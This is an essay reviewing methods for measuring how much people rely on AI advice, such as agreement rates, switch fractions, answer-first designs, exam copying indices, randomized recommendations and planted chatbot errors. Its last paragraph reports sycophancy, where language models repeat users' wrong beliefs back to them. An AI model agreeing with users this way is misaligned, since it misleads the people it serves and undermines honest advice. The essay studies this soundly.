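The researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the effect of revealing the assessments within each set. On agreeing listings, revealing them raised agreement with right recommendations from 70.8% to 80.0% and with wrong ones from 62.5% to 75.0%. On conflicting listings, both figures changed by no more than a point. Averaged over all listings in each set, agreement rose by about ten points on agreeing listings and less than half a point on conflicting ones. A difference in baseline can't plausibly explain this, because participants had at least as much room to move toward the AI on conflicting listings.

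Showing people that the two assessments matched therefore seems to have made the AI more influential, even though matching assessments were no more likely to be right. The result for conflicting listings is less clear, because seeing the conflict might have changed nobody's mind or moved similar numbers of people in each direction. The photo-based assessment also tended to call prices reasonable, so participants may not have taken its disagreement very seriously.

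### When the AI changes

Even with the same people and cases, changing the recommendations changes how often people would match them without seeing any advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, final agreement on the reoffending task was 80% with one AI and 85% with a panel of five. The researchers assigned participants to these conditions at random, but they measured agreement with the single AI's answer in one condition and with the majority's answer in the other. A majority of several AIs is often more accurate than one of them, so people may match it more often without being influenced by it.

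Initial agreement, calculated as in the table above, was about 70% for the single AI and 75% for the panel. If participants had switched equally often in both conditions, this difference alone would have produced about three of the five points. The switching rate was 33% with the single AI and 40% with the panel, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers sensibly did not interpret the higher agreement as greater reliance.

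The same thing happens when a hospital updates its AI. Suppose doctors working alone are right on 85% of films, and an update raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 92%. If their errors are independent and each film has two possible answers, baseline agreement rises from

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71

to

0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.79.

A doctor who never looks at the AI would appear to override it on 29% of films before the update and 21% afterwards. A manager watching the override rate might conclude that the doctor had become complacent, when the only change was that the AI made fewer mistakes.

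If doctors do use the advice and switch in a quarter of disagreements both before and after, the update alone lowers the override rate from about 22% to 15%. If the rate fell to 10% instead, and doctors still never dropped an answer the AI shared, the conversion rate must have risen to about 51%. That might be complacency or a reasonable response to a better AI. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-rely on less reliable automation, so an update could change both baseline agreement and the conversion rate.

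A hospital could separate these changes by keeping a set of films that its doctors have read without AI, and running the old and new versions of the AI on them. The difference in how often each version matches the doctors' answers estimates the change in baseline agreement. The set should resemble the hospital's current cases, or a change in the mix of patients could distort the comparison.

### When an explanation changes the person's own judgment

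An explanation can also raise agreement by helping people judge the case for themselves. Suppose a doctor misses a hairline crack, and the AI's answer is "fracture", with an arrow pointing to the crack. The doctor looks there, sees it and writes "fracture". The doctor might have given the same answer if the screen had shown only the arrow. *In Search of Verifiability* makes a related point about accuracy. When explanations improve results, it may be unclear whether they improved the decision process or persuaded people to trust the AI blindly.

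Suppose doctors would match the AI on 70% of films without help and on 80% if they saw only the arrows. In both cases, seeing the AI's recommendation makes them switch to its answer in a quarter of the remaining disagreements. Agreement is then 77.5% without arrows and 85% with them. The arrows have raised agreement by 7.5 points, although the doctors are no more likely to defer to a recommendation that conflicts with their own judgment.

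Random assignment still gives a sound estimate of how adding the arrows affects agreement. But it doesn't separate the effect of seeing the evidence from the effect of being more willing to accept the AI's advice without checking it. The difference matters when the AI marks a harmless shadow as a fracture. A doctor may reject the recommendation after examining the shadow, or accept it because the arrow is reassuring. The highlighted paths on the hard mazes, for example, helped people reject wrong suggestions.

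Mishra and colleagues suspect that their explanations did little of this kind, because participants could already see the photographs and specifications. That is plausible, but a sentence about a car's mileage could still make someone notice a number they had overlooked. Researchers could test this by adding a group that sees the same evidence highlighted without the AI's verdict. This works best when the highlighting doesn't reveal the verdict. A doctor who sees an arrow on an X-ray still has to decide what it points to, but a participant who reads that a car's mileage is "far too high for this price" already knows the AI's verdict.

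## What a first answer before the advice shows, and what it misses

In an answer-first study, researchers treat the answer a person gives before seeing the advice as the one they would have given without it. If a doctor writes "no fracture", sees that the AI recommends "fracture", and changes the diagnosis, the researchers attribute the change to the recommendation.

That inference assumes that the doctor took as much care over the first answer as over a real diagnosis, and that advice on earlier films had not already shaped it. It also assumes that writing the answer down did not change how the doctor treated the advice, and that the doctor would have kept the answer if no advice had appeared. Any of these assumptions can fail, but the first answer still allows much better measures of reliance than agreement does.

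### Measuring movement from the first answer

The simplest measure is the *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* reports alongside agreement:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements

It estimates the conversion rate, using the recorded first answer in place of the true unaided one. Schemmer and colleagues split it by whether the first answer or the advice was right. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, among those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the first answer, among those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Higher values are better for both.

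Suppose a doctor reads 100 films in an answer-first study, each with two possible answers:

| First answer and advice | Films | Final answer matches the AI | Final answer differs from the AI | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 80 | 80 | 0 | None |
| Different, AI right | 12 | 6 | 6 | RAIR = 6/12 = 50% |
| Different, doctor right | 8 | 2 | 6 | RSR = 6/8 = 75% |

The doctor switches on 8 of the 20 disagreements, so the switch fraction is 40%. The agreement rate is 88%.

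In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions. On the first six questions, participants who overestimated their own score agreed with the AI 59% of the time, and those who judged their score accurately agreed 69% of the time. The gap between their switch fractions, 32% and 53%, was twice as large. If nobody dropped an answer the AI shared, both groups had started at roughly 35% to 40% agreement, and counting those shared answers made the difference between the groups look smaller. *Knowing About Knowing* concludes that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance, but the grouping is partly circular because the researchers compared each participant's estimated score with their actual score after advice. Someone who turns down correct advice gets a lower score, and so is more likely to count as an overestimator.

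RAIR and RSR need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The 100 participants who saw advice without explanations had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, so they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Participants who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have produced nearly the same two figures, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

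Among the 99 participants who also saw explanations, RAIR was 38.9% and RSR was 69.5%. The gap between the rates of switching to right advice and to wrong advice grew from about 1.5 points to 8. Each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 7-point increase has a standard error of about 6 points if the rates are independent. The explanations may have helped people judge the advice, but the evidence is weak.

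For numerical answers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moves toward the advice as a share of the initial distance:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor estimates a child's bone age at 10 years, sees the AI's estimate of 12, and settles on 11. The weight of advice is 1/2. It would be 0 if the doctor stayed at 10, and 1 if the doctor moved to 12.

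The weight of advice is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, trivial changes produce large weights. If the advice is 12, a doctor who starts at 11.9 and rounds up to 12 has a weight of 1, the same as one who abandoned a firm opinion. A doctor who drifts from 11.9 to 11.8 has a weight of −1. Replacing negative values with zero would make such random drift look like reliance, as it does for the acceptance rates discussed earlier.

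### What leaving out initial agreement costs

All four measures exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice. When a person and an AI usually agree, few cases remain. Suppose they agree at first on 900 of 1,000 films, and the AI is right on 80 of the remaining 100. RSR then depends on only the other 20. If its true value is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

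Estimates for individual people are worse. In *Knowing About Knowing*, the AI gave wrong advice on two of the first six questions, so each participant's RSR for that set came from at most two answers and could only be 0%, 50%, 100% or undefined. As a result, the standard deviations across participants were between 43 and 47 percentage points.

In Casolin and colleagues' bird-identification experiment, each participant judged 12 pictures. If a participant's first answers all match the AI's, RAIR and RSR both become 0/0. Casolin and colleagues enter 50% for both, to represent neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. Leaving the values undefined would be better, because filling them in can distort the averages. If the true RAIR is 30% but a tenth of participants have no usable cases, entering 50% for them raises the average to 32%. If more of these participants see one kind of explanation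 than another, the substitution alone creates a difference between the averages for the two kinds.

The 0/0 problem arises because Casolin and colleagues calculate the measures for each participant and then average them, whereas Schemmer and colleagues pool everyone's cases. In an example from Casolin and colleagues, one participant gives a single wrong first answer and ignores the correct advice, while the other gives two and accepts correct advice both times. Pooling gives a RAIR of 2/3, while averaging the two people gives 1/2. The pooled figure measures how often people took an opportunity to correct themselves, and the average describes how a typical participant behaved. The two figures can differ widely when people who disagree with the AI more often also respond to it differently.

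Researchers can get more disagreements by choosing cases the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they selected reviews for the experiment so that it was right on only half. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* also used equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, and still asked each of its 46 participants to judge 120 patients, because only half of the possible outcomes count toward RAIR and RSR. Selecting cases this way gives more usable ones, but people may notice that the AI is often wrong and take its advice less readily than they would if it were right 86% of the time.

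The remaining cases also differ from ordinary work. In the earlier example of 700 easy films and 300 hard ones, the doctor's unaided answer differed from the AI's on 27 easy films and 138 hard ones. Hard films were 30% of the total but 84% of the disagreements. A switch fraction from these films therefore mostly measures how the doctor responds to advice on hard cases, and is weak evidence of what the doctor would do if the AI made a mistake on an easy one.

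### Answering first changes the response to advice

Committing to an answer before seeing advice can make people defend that answer, or it can make them study the case more closely and judge the advice better. Either way, they may treat the advice differently from people who see it at once. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared these two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's estimates immediately, and eight saw them after recording their own diagnoses. A red triangle flagged each finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%.

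The radiologists' final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings when they saw the advice at once and 89% when they answered first. Neither figure means much alone, because the AI flagged only 11% of findings and every answer on the form was initially set to "no", so a radiologist who clicked nothing would have matched the AI on 89%. The difference between the groups is more informative. Radiologists who saw the advice at once reported 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The one-sided p-values were 0.04 for overall agreement and 0.07 for the flagged findings, against a significance threshold of 0.1.

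Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just above and just below the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence was similar but only those above it had a flag. The estimated chance that a radiologist reported a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold when radiologists saw the advice immediately, and by 11 points when they answered first. The flags probably didn't cause all of the 11-point jump, because radiologists who answered first added only 47 flagged findings after seeing the advice, about 4% of the flagged findings they judged. So the difference between the two jumps is better evidence of reliance than the size of either.

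After seeing the advice, the answer-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, 65 of them to match the AI. The group's first answers must have matched the AI on about 88.4% of findings, so its switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements changed to match the AI, was about 5%. If the radiologists who saw the advice at once would have had the same baseline without it, their 91% agreement implies that the advice converted about 22% of would-be disagreements. That is about four times the switch fraction, but the 22% has a very wide margin of error because the study had only 19 radiologists and the two agreement rates are so similar.

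The effect of answering first also seemed to depend on the stakes. Radiologists reported 76% of the AI-flagged findings that needed no urgent care when they saw the advice immediately, and 65% when they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings regardless of the AI. An answer-first estimate might therefore transfer fairly well to urgent diagnoses but poorly to minor ones.

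Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested answering first as a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion at once and others worked without AI. The forcing group combined three designs, in which people answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

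When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing designs. When people also had to choose a replacement ingredient, the figures were 30% and 26%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

We can use the group without AI to compare the effects of right and wrong advice. The first row below uses the published figures. We calculated the second from those figures and the overall accuracy, using the fact that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures.

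| Picture | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% correct | 8% correct | 27% correct |
| AI right | about 40% correct | about 72% correct | about 67% correct |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points when people saw them at once, and by 22 points in the forcing designs. Right suggestions raised accuracy by about 32 points and 27 points. Forcing removed nearly half of the harm and about a sixth of the benefit. If people had only become more stubborn, we would expect the two reductions to be more similar, so some of them probably thought harder. But only one of the three designs asked for a first answer, so the pooled results can't isolate the effect of answering first, although Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three.

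The radiologists' results look more like stubbornness. On the findings where experts disagree least, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it slightly less often, both when it was right (94% versus 96%) and when it was wrong (34% versus 38%). These differences are too small for us to be sure of that explanation.

Answering first doesn't always have a large effect. In the noisy-picture experiments by Tejeda and colleagues, average accuracy with AI was only one to three points lower when people answered first. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own, with a similar setup, that detected no difference between the designs. When studies do find a difference, the advice mostly has less influence after a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that answering first may explain their low RAIR, and call their measure an approximation of real behaviour.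 In a workplace where people see the advice from the start, the switch fraction is more likely to underestimate reliance than to overestimate it.

### Lessons from earlier advice

People give their first answer before they see the advice on that case, but usually after they have seen advice on many others. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, participants diagnosed colds, influenza or dengue fever with two AI systems, one of which the researchers had trained on far too many dengue cases. As participants worked with that system, they diagnosed dengue more often even before they saw its advice on a new patient. With the other system, their first diagnoses of dengue and influenza became less common over time.

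These first answers were no longer what people would have said without the AI. If someone learns from the biased system to diagnose dengue too often, their first answers will match its recommendations more often. Those matches will count as initial agreement, so the switch fraction will miss the AI's influence on them. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so the result needs confirming. But any long answer-first study could have the same problem, particularly if participants learn the right answer after each case.

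A separate group that never sees the AI would show how first answers change with practice alone. Comparing that group's first answers with those of the group that sees the AI's advice would show what people had learned from the AI, whether a bias or a useful skill.

### Second thoughts

People also change their answers without advice. A doctor who looks at an X-ray again may notice a crack or correct a misclick. In a task with two options, if someone's first answer differs from the AI's, any change counts as a switch to the AI's answer, whatever the reason.

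Suppose doctors change 8% of their answers on a second look without advice, and have a switch fraction of 20% with it. If the advice acts only on people who would otherwise have kept their answer, the share of those people it converts is

(0.20 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.13.

About a third of the apparent influence came from people reconsidering their answers on their own. To measure the 8%, researchers can have a group judge the same cases twice without seeing a recommendation in between. The group's cases should resemble those where people initially disagreed with the AI, because people are more likely to reconsider answers to hard cases.

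Without such a group, changes away from the AI's answer give a rough indication. In the knee MRI study by Campagner and colleagues, the radiologists moved away from the AI's answer about as often as toward it, so some of their few switches were probably second thoughts. The veterinary radiologists gave roughly 9,300 first answers that matched the AI's, and changed only five of them. Their other 65 changes were to first answers that differed from the AI's. If second thoughts were equally rare in those cases, we would expect less than one of the 65 changes to be a second thought.

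That comparison probably underestimates how often people have second thoughts. People tend to disagree with an accurate AI on harder cases, and seeing that the AI agrees can discourage them from reconsidering. The five changes might also have been reactions to the advice, for example if a radiologist distrusted the AI. Still, to explain most of the 65 switches, second thoughts would have to be far more common when radiologists disagreed with the AI than when they agreed with it.

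### Agreement without review

Suppose a doctor accepts an AI's diagnosis of a broken forearm without looking at the X-ray, but would have made the same diagnosis after looking. The decision doesn't depend on the AI's recommendation in the counterfactual sense, but nobody has reviewed the X-ray.

Changing the recommendation instead of removing it reveals the problem. If the AI had wrongly answered "no fracture", this doctor would have accepted that too, despite being able to spot the break, whereas a doctor who looked at the film would have rejected it. A hospital that tells patients a doctor checks every AI diagnosis is promising protection against this kind of error. A doctor who doesn't open the film provides no such protection, however often the AI is right.

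The usual measures of influence can't detect whether a doctor reviewed a case before accepting the AI's diagnosis. Suppose a doctor working alone would match the AI on 96 of 100 films, but with the AI accepts all 100 diagnoses without opening a film. A second doctor would also match the AI on 96 films alone, but studies every film and decides that the AI is right about the other four. For both doctors, agreement is 100%, the conversion rate is 100%, and the advice changed 4% of the diagnoses. A low estimate of influence therefore doesn't prove that a doctor reviewed the films independently.

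Requiring everyone to answer before the advice appears makes a study a worse test of oversight. A doctor who normally leaves films unopened has to open them to give a sensible first diagnosis. The study may find, perhaps correctly, that the doctor is competent and rarely needs the AI, but it doesn't show what the doctor does on the night shift, when no first answer is required.

A doctor might also review only part of a film, stopping once the AI agrees with a first impression and leaving the rest of the bone unchecked. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research showing that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. If a study records only diagnoses, an incomplete search looks the same as a complete one unless the doctor missed something that would have changed the diagnosis.

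### Looking for evidence of review

To find out whether people review cases, researchers need to observe what they do before deciding. Software can record whether a doctor opened an image, enlarged it or looked at earlier scans. It can also record what people do after agreeing with the AI. In the veterinary study, radiologists could say for each finding whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, those who saw the advice at once wanted a second opinion 1% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had answered first. When the radiologist reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, the figures were 11% for those who saw the advice at once and 6% for those who had answered first.

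This suggests that radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately used its agreement as a reason not to consult a colleague, and its disagreement as a reason to consult one. A measure of switching would miss both effects. But the standard errors were about one point for the first two figures and three to four points for the others. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, so a few people could account for the whole pattern.

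Changes in people's confidence can also show whether they used advice that left their answer unchanged. If a doctor's confidence in "fracture" rises from 70% to 95% after the AI agrees, the advice has affected the doctor's judgment and may affect what they do next. Casolin and colleagues measured confidence before and after the advice on a five-point scale, and average confidence rose by about 0.2 points, with or without explanations. That average includes cases where people changed their answer. To detect the effect of confirmation, researchers would need to report the cases of initial agreement separately and compare them with a group that answered twice without advice.

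The radiologists' confidence ratings did not show the difference that the second opinions suggested. When a radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the radiologists rated its likelihood at 0.89 on average if they had seen the advice from the start, and 0.90 if they had answered first. They may have been about equally sure in both designs, or the scale may have been too coarse to show a difference, since it moved in steps of 10% and many ratings must have been close to the top. Even a clear rise in confidence would not show that a doctor had skipped the review, because agreement can also reassure a doctor who has checked the film thoroughly.

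Another approach is to record whether people consult the evidence behind the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measured how often participants used the AI's explanations and the underlying evidence. People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less, which fits the idea that some people accept the AI's account instead of checking its source. However, explanation use accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reported reliance, and the study doesn't establish which came first. People may have checked the evidence because they distrusted the AI, or trusted it less after seeing the evidence.

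Response time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Radiologists who saw the AI's advice at once did not finish much faster than the others, as we would expect if they had accepted its answers without looking at the X-rays. The median time per image was 152 seconds in one group and 139 in the other, and the averages were almost equal. This is some evidence against widespread skipping, but individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute per image to more than six minutes. A total time also can't show whether someone examined all 33 findings or spent most of the time on two of them.

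The time people spend on the advice is also informative. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who had answered first often spent little time on the AI's estimates. Together with the 70 revisions, this suggests that they paid little attention to the advice, so their low switch fraction may reflect the study's design more than how persuasive the AI was.

Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the relevant part of an image before accepting a diagnosis. It would identify a doctor who looked only at the AI's answer, and it could show whether people search less of an image once the AI has agreed with them. But a doctor can look at a hairline crack without recognising it, and an experienced doctor may need only a second to see an obvious break. Short viewing times and few eye movements are therefore most informative when researchers compare them with the same doctor's behaviour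 on similar images without AI.

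## When agreement does carry information about reliance

Agreement is good evidence of reliance when the person was unlikely to give the same answer alone. Suppose an AI examines an X-ray of a child's hand and estimates a bone age of 137 months. A doctor who writes "137 months" in the report has almost certainly used the AI's figure. But if the AI reports an obvious fracture and the doctor does too, the doctor may not have looked at the AI's output.

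### How much one match tells us

Imagine that there are only two kinds of doctor. One always copies the AI and therefore always matches it. The other ignores the AI and matches it with probability b, the baseline agreement for that case. By Bayes' rule, seeing a match multiplies the odds that the doctor is a copier by

1/b.

A match multiplies the odds that a doctor is a copier by 1.25 if b is 0.8, and by 100 if b is 0.01. Suppose one doctor in five is a copier, so the odds are 1 to 4 before we see any answers. A match then raises the probability that a given doctor is a copier from 20% to 24% if b is 0.8, and to 96% if b is 0.01.

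A doctor who copied the AI might still have reached the same answer alone. If copiers working without the AI would match its answer as often as other doctors do, the probability that a matching decision depended on the advice is about 5% in the first case and 95% in the second. A match on a rare answer is therefore stronger evidence of reliance, because the doctor is more likely to have copied it and a copier would be unlikely to have reached it alone.

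Real doctors can follow the AI in some cases and not in others. If a doctor either ignores the AI or switches to its answer in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, a match multiplies the odds that the doctor is the kind who switches by only 1.1 when b is 0.8, but by about 41 when b is 0.01. The calculation also assumes that the doctor couldn't have learned the AI's answer another way, such as from a colleague who had seen it.

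Above all, b has to be right for this doctor and this answer, because a long run of ordinary matches may just mean that the doctor is good at the job. If b = 0.8, ten matches in a row multiply the odds of copying by about 9, provided the cases are independent. But if the doctor is unusually good and would match the AI on 95% of such cases working alone, the same ten matches multiply the odds by less than 2.

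### Answers that few people would give alone

A match with the AI's answer is stronger evidence of reliance when people rarely choose that answer without advice. More answer options don't necessarily make a match more informative, because two accurate parties will still usually both choose the right one. On a question with ten options, a match on an odd wrong answer may be strong evidence of reliance, even though a match on the right answer is almost no evidence.

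An exact match with an AI's number is evidence of reliance when people have to estimate the number. Two doctors who judge bone age by eye will seldom both arrive at 137 months. But accountants adding up the same column of figures should all get the same total, so a match between an accountant and an AI would be little evidence of reliance.

Long passages of identical text are even stronger evidence of reliance. Even a writer with a 50% chance of matching each word would reproduce a given 20-word sentence only about once in a million attempts. Stock phrases are an exception, as is standard code that most programmers would write the same way. A shared unusual variable name or pointless extra line is better evidence of copying.

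*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The chance that lawyers working from a law library would have come up with the same six cases (b) is practically zero. We can therefore conclude that the lawyers relied on the model without knowing what they would have written alone.

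For longer documents, researchers can measure how much of the text came from the AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) estimates this fraction mainly by comparing short runs of consecutive words in the AI's suggestions and the participant's final submission, which detects near-verbatim reuse. A second measure compares numerical representations of meaning, so it also counts paraphrases. Its baseline is higher, though, because two people writing about the same subject will often make the same points. To interpret it, we would want to know how similar the AI's suggestions are to essays by people who never saw them.

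### How exam boards look for copying

Exam boards face much the same problem when two students hand in similar answers. Both may simply know the material. One widely studied measure is the omega index, which James Wollack introduced in 1997. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, explain how it works. A statistical model estimates the probability that a student of a given ability would choose each option on each question. In the version that treats one student as the source, the examiner takes the source's answers as fixed and finds the probability π that the suspected copier would have chosen the same answer to each question without copying. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of matches. With M here for the observed number,

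ω = (M − Σπ) / √Σπ(1 − π).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of matches if the student did not copy. The probabilities π play the role of baseline agreement, with a separate probability for each question.

Suppose an exam has 50 questions with four options each, and the source got 40 right and 10 wrong. Without copying, the suspected copier has a 0.7 chance of choosing the right answer to any question and a 0.1 chance of choosing any particular wrong one. The expected number of matches is 40 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.1, or 29, with a standard deviation of about 3.05. The two students match on 38 questions, 31 that the source got right and 7 that the source got wrong. Omega is therefore (38 − 29)/3.05, or about 2.95. An honest student would reach or exceed that value about once in 600 times.

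Six of the nine extra matches come from the ten questions that the source got wrong. Under the 1/b rule, a shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, while a shared wrong answer multiplies them by 10. A wrong answer that many students choose is weaker evidence of copying, because its probability under the model is higher. Misleading features, such as the growth plate that looks like a fracture, therefore distort this method less than they distort formulas that spread errors evenly.

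Romero and colleagues prove that counting matches is the best possible test if the probabilities are known, but in practice examiners have to estimate them. In simulations based on twelve national exams in Colombia, the researchers found that a version of omega detected the most copying among the indices they compared that kept false alarms at the intended rate. Van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006) developed an alternative using the exact distribution of chance matches instead of a normal approximation. *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests* (Uçar and Doğan, 2026) still compares omega with another index.

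Romero and colleagues nevertheless warn that no index is conclusive proof. Students with similar schooling may give similar answers, and the model of how they answer may be wrong. Screening many pairs also produces false alarms. If an examiner checked 6,000 pairs of honest students, about ten would have an omega of 2.95 or more.

American bar examiners have a simpler way to find the baseline, which Wollack and Albanese (2016) describe in *How to Keep Cheaters from Passing the Bar Exam*. The examiners pair people who took the same versions of the exam in different jurisdictions and so could not have copied from each other. They then compare the suspicious pair with these 2,000 to 6,000 pairs on four measures, including the number of questions to which both people gave the same wrong answer.

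A hospital could check its doctors for reliance on its AI the way exam boards check students for copying, with the AI as the suspected source. But it would need many answers from doctors who hadn't seen the AI's advice. Exam boards can compare against thousands of students who almost certainly didn't copy from the suspected source, while a hospital where every doctor uses the AI has no such group.

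### Giving different people different advice

The bar exam also uses several versions of the test, and neighbours get different ones. If someone scores badly against the answer key for their own version but well against their neighbour's, Wollack and Albanese consider this a strong sign of copying. Researchers can do the same with AI advice by showing different people different recommendations for the same case.

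Suppose 200 doctors read the same X-ray, and a coin toss decides whether each doctor sees "fracture" or "no fracture" as the AI's recommendation. Of the doctors who see "fracture", 90% diagnose a fracture, compared with 60% of those who see "no fracture". If the doctors had ignored the advice, the two figures would differ only by chance. The recommendation therefore changed the answer of about 30% of the doctors, or more if some reacted against it.

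The doctors did not have to answer before seeing the advice. Randomizing the advice also sets the agreement we would expect without influence at 50%, because a doctor who ignores advice chosen by coin toss will match it half the time, regardless of skill. In the example, agreement is 90% in one group and 40% in the other, so the average is 65%, which is 15 points above that baseline.

This experiment compares one recommendation with another, not with no recommendation. It therefore also detects both a wavering doctor who drops a correct diagnosis only if the AI finds nothing and a doctor who accepts every AI diagnosis without looking at the film.

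Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, varied the advice in a study of pension savings. They asked 400 employed adults in South Korea, who all choose the investments in their workplace pensions, to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Participants saw each product's past returns and risk, and earned a bonus based on their portfolio's performance in a simulation. They chose an allocation, saw the one an AI recommended, and could then revise their own.

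The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two recommendations. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had worked from the same information, but GPT-4 Turbo put 30% of its portfolio in one very risky product, while GPT-4o produced a more conservative portfolio with 5% in that product. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI but not which one. Half of them also saw a short rationale.

Choi and colleagues placed each final portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. If everyone had copied the advice, the two groups' averages would have differed by 1, and if everyone had ignored it, by about 0. The estimated difference was 0.368, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.303 to 0.433, so the groups' average portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. The rationales had no detectable effect.

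The estimate adjusts for participants' first allocations but does not assume that people would have kept them on their own. Second thoughts should be equally common in both groups, so they cancel out. They could still affect the study's other findings, that 81% of participants revised their portfolio and 95% of those who did moved toward the advice. Seeing their first allocations beside the AI's recommendation might also have made people less willing to change them.

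An exact match would have been excellent evidence of copying in this task, because there are about 30 million ways to divide a balance among eleven products, even using only multiples of five percent. GPT-4o produced its most common portfolio in only 16 of 100 identical requests. But counting exact matches would have missed most of the advice's influence, because people who revised typically made only about half of the suggested change.

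Comparing the two groups also misses any influence the recommendations share. Both recommended portfolios put nothing into Product 9, which had lost money over most periods. If seeing either recommendation led people to drop that product, the effect would appear in both groups and cancel out. To measure it, the researchers would have needed a group that revised without advice.

### Planting errors

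Researchers can't always find two reasonable recommendations, so they often insert a mistake into the AI's output and see whether people repeat it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*) planted plausible misinformation in the replies of a chatbot that 77 participants used to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They then measured how much of the misinformation ended up in participants' final answers.

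How strongly a repeated error indicates reliance again depends on b. If a chatbot invents a closing time for a museum and the same time appears in someone's itinerary, the person almost certainly got it from the chatbot. Repeated errors in the quiz are harder to interpret, because participants ranked items by their importance for survival, and people may make the same mistakes as the chatbot on their own. Liu and colleagues also had participants do one quiz trial without the chatbot, which gives some idea of how people rank such items alone, though it is most useful if the items are the same.

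Planted errors can make an experiment less realistic. Liu and colleagues set time limits that made participants need the chatbot, told them to use it, and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take the tasks seriously. These conditions suit the study's aim of learning how people behave while relying on a chatbot. But we shouldn't take the resulting rate as an estimate of how often people repeat errors when they can take their time or ignore the chatbot. Errors that a researcher considers plausible may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a chatbot really makes.

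Participants who notice a planted error may also trust the AI less afterwards. A doctor who catches an absurd diagnosis on the third film may check the next 20 more carefully, and the experiment will then underestimate how much the doctor normally relies on the AI. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses its model of judges to examine a related problem. Experiments usually assume that a person's decision on one case doesn't depend on whether other cases came with advice. When that assumption fails, researchers can underestimate the effect of the advice because of how they assigned cases to judges.

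One remedy is to plant a single error near the end of each participant's session. The error then can't affect the earlier answers, but it provides only one useful observation per person. Nobody should plant errors in the care of real patients. But if a hospital has two approved AI systems that disagree about a film, and doctors have no reason to prefer either, it could randomly choose which recommendation to show.

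### Conversations with language models

A match is harder to define when people talk to a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user choosing between two options who accepts the model's argument for one but picks the other. It is unclear whether that person relies on the model. A user might also take a single sentence from a reply, or adopt its general approach but none of its wording. The researchers suggest measuring how much people edit their drafts after using the model, how similar the final text is to the model's output, and how the model's influence develops over several turns.

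Transcripts can help, but they often leave out what matters most, which is what the user would have done without the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which analyses 250,000 conversations, sorts users by whether they used the AI's output directly, asked for explanations, adapted it, criticised it or rejected it. "Direct use" covers people who appear to take the output without edits or follow-up questions. That would include both a programmer who copies code without reading it and one who recognises it as exactly what they were about to write.

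The model may also be agreeing with the user. When users state an opinion, language models often repeat it back, a tendency called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

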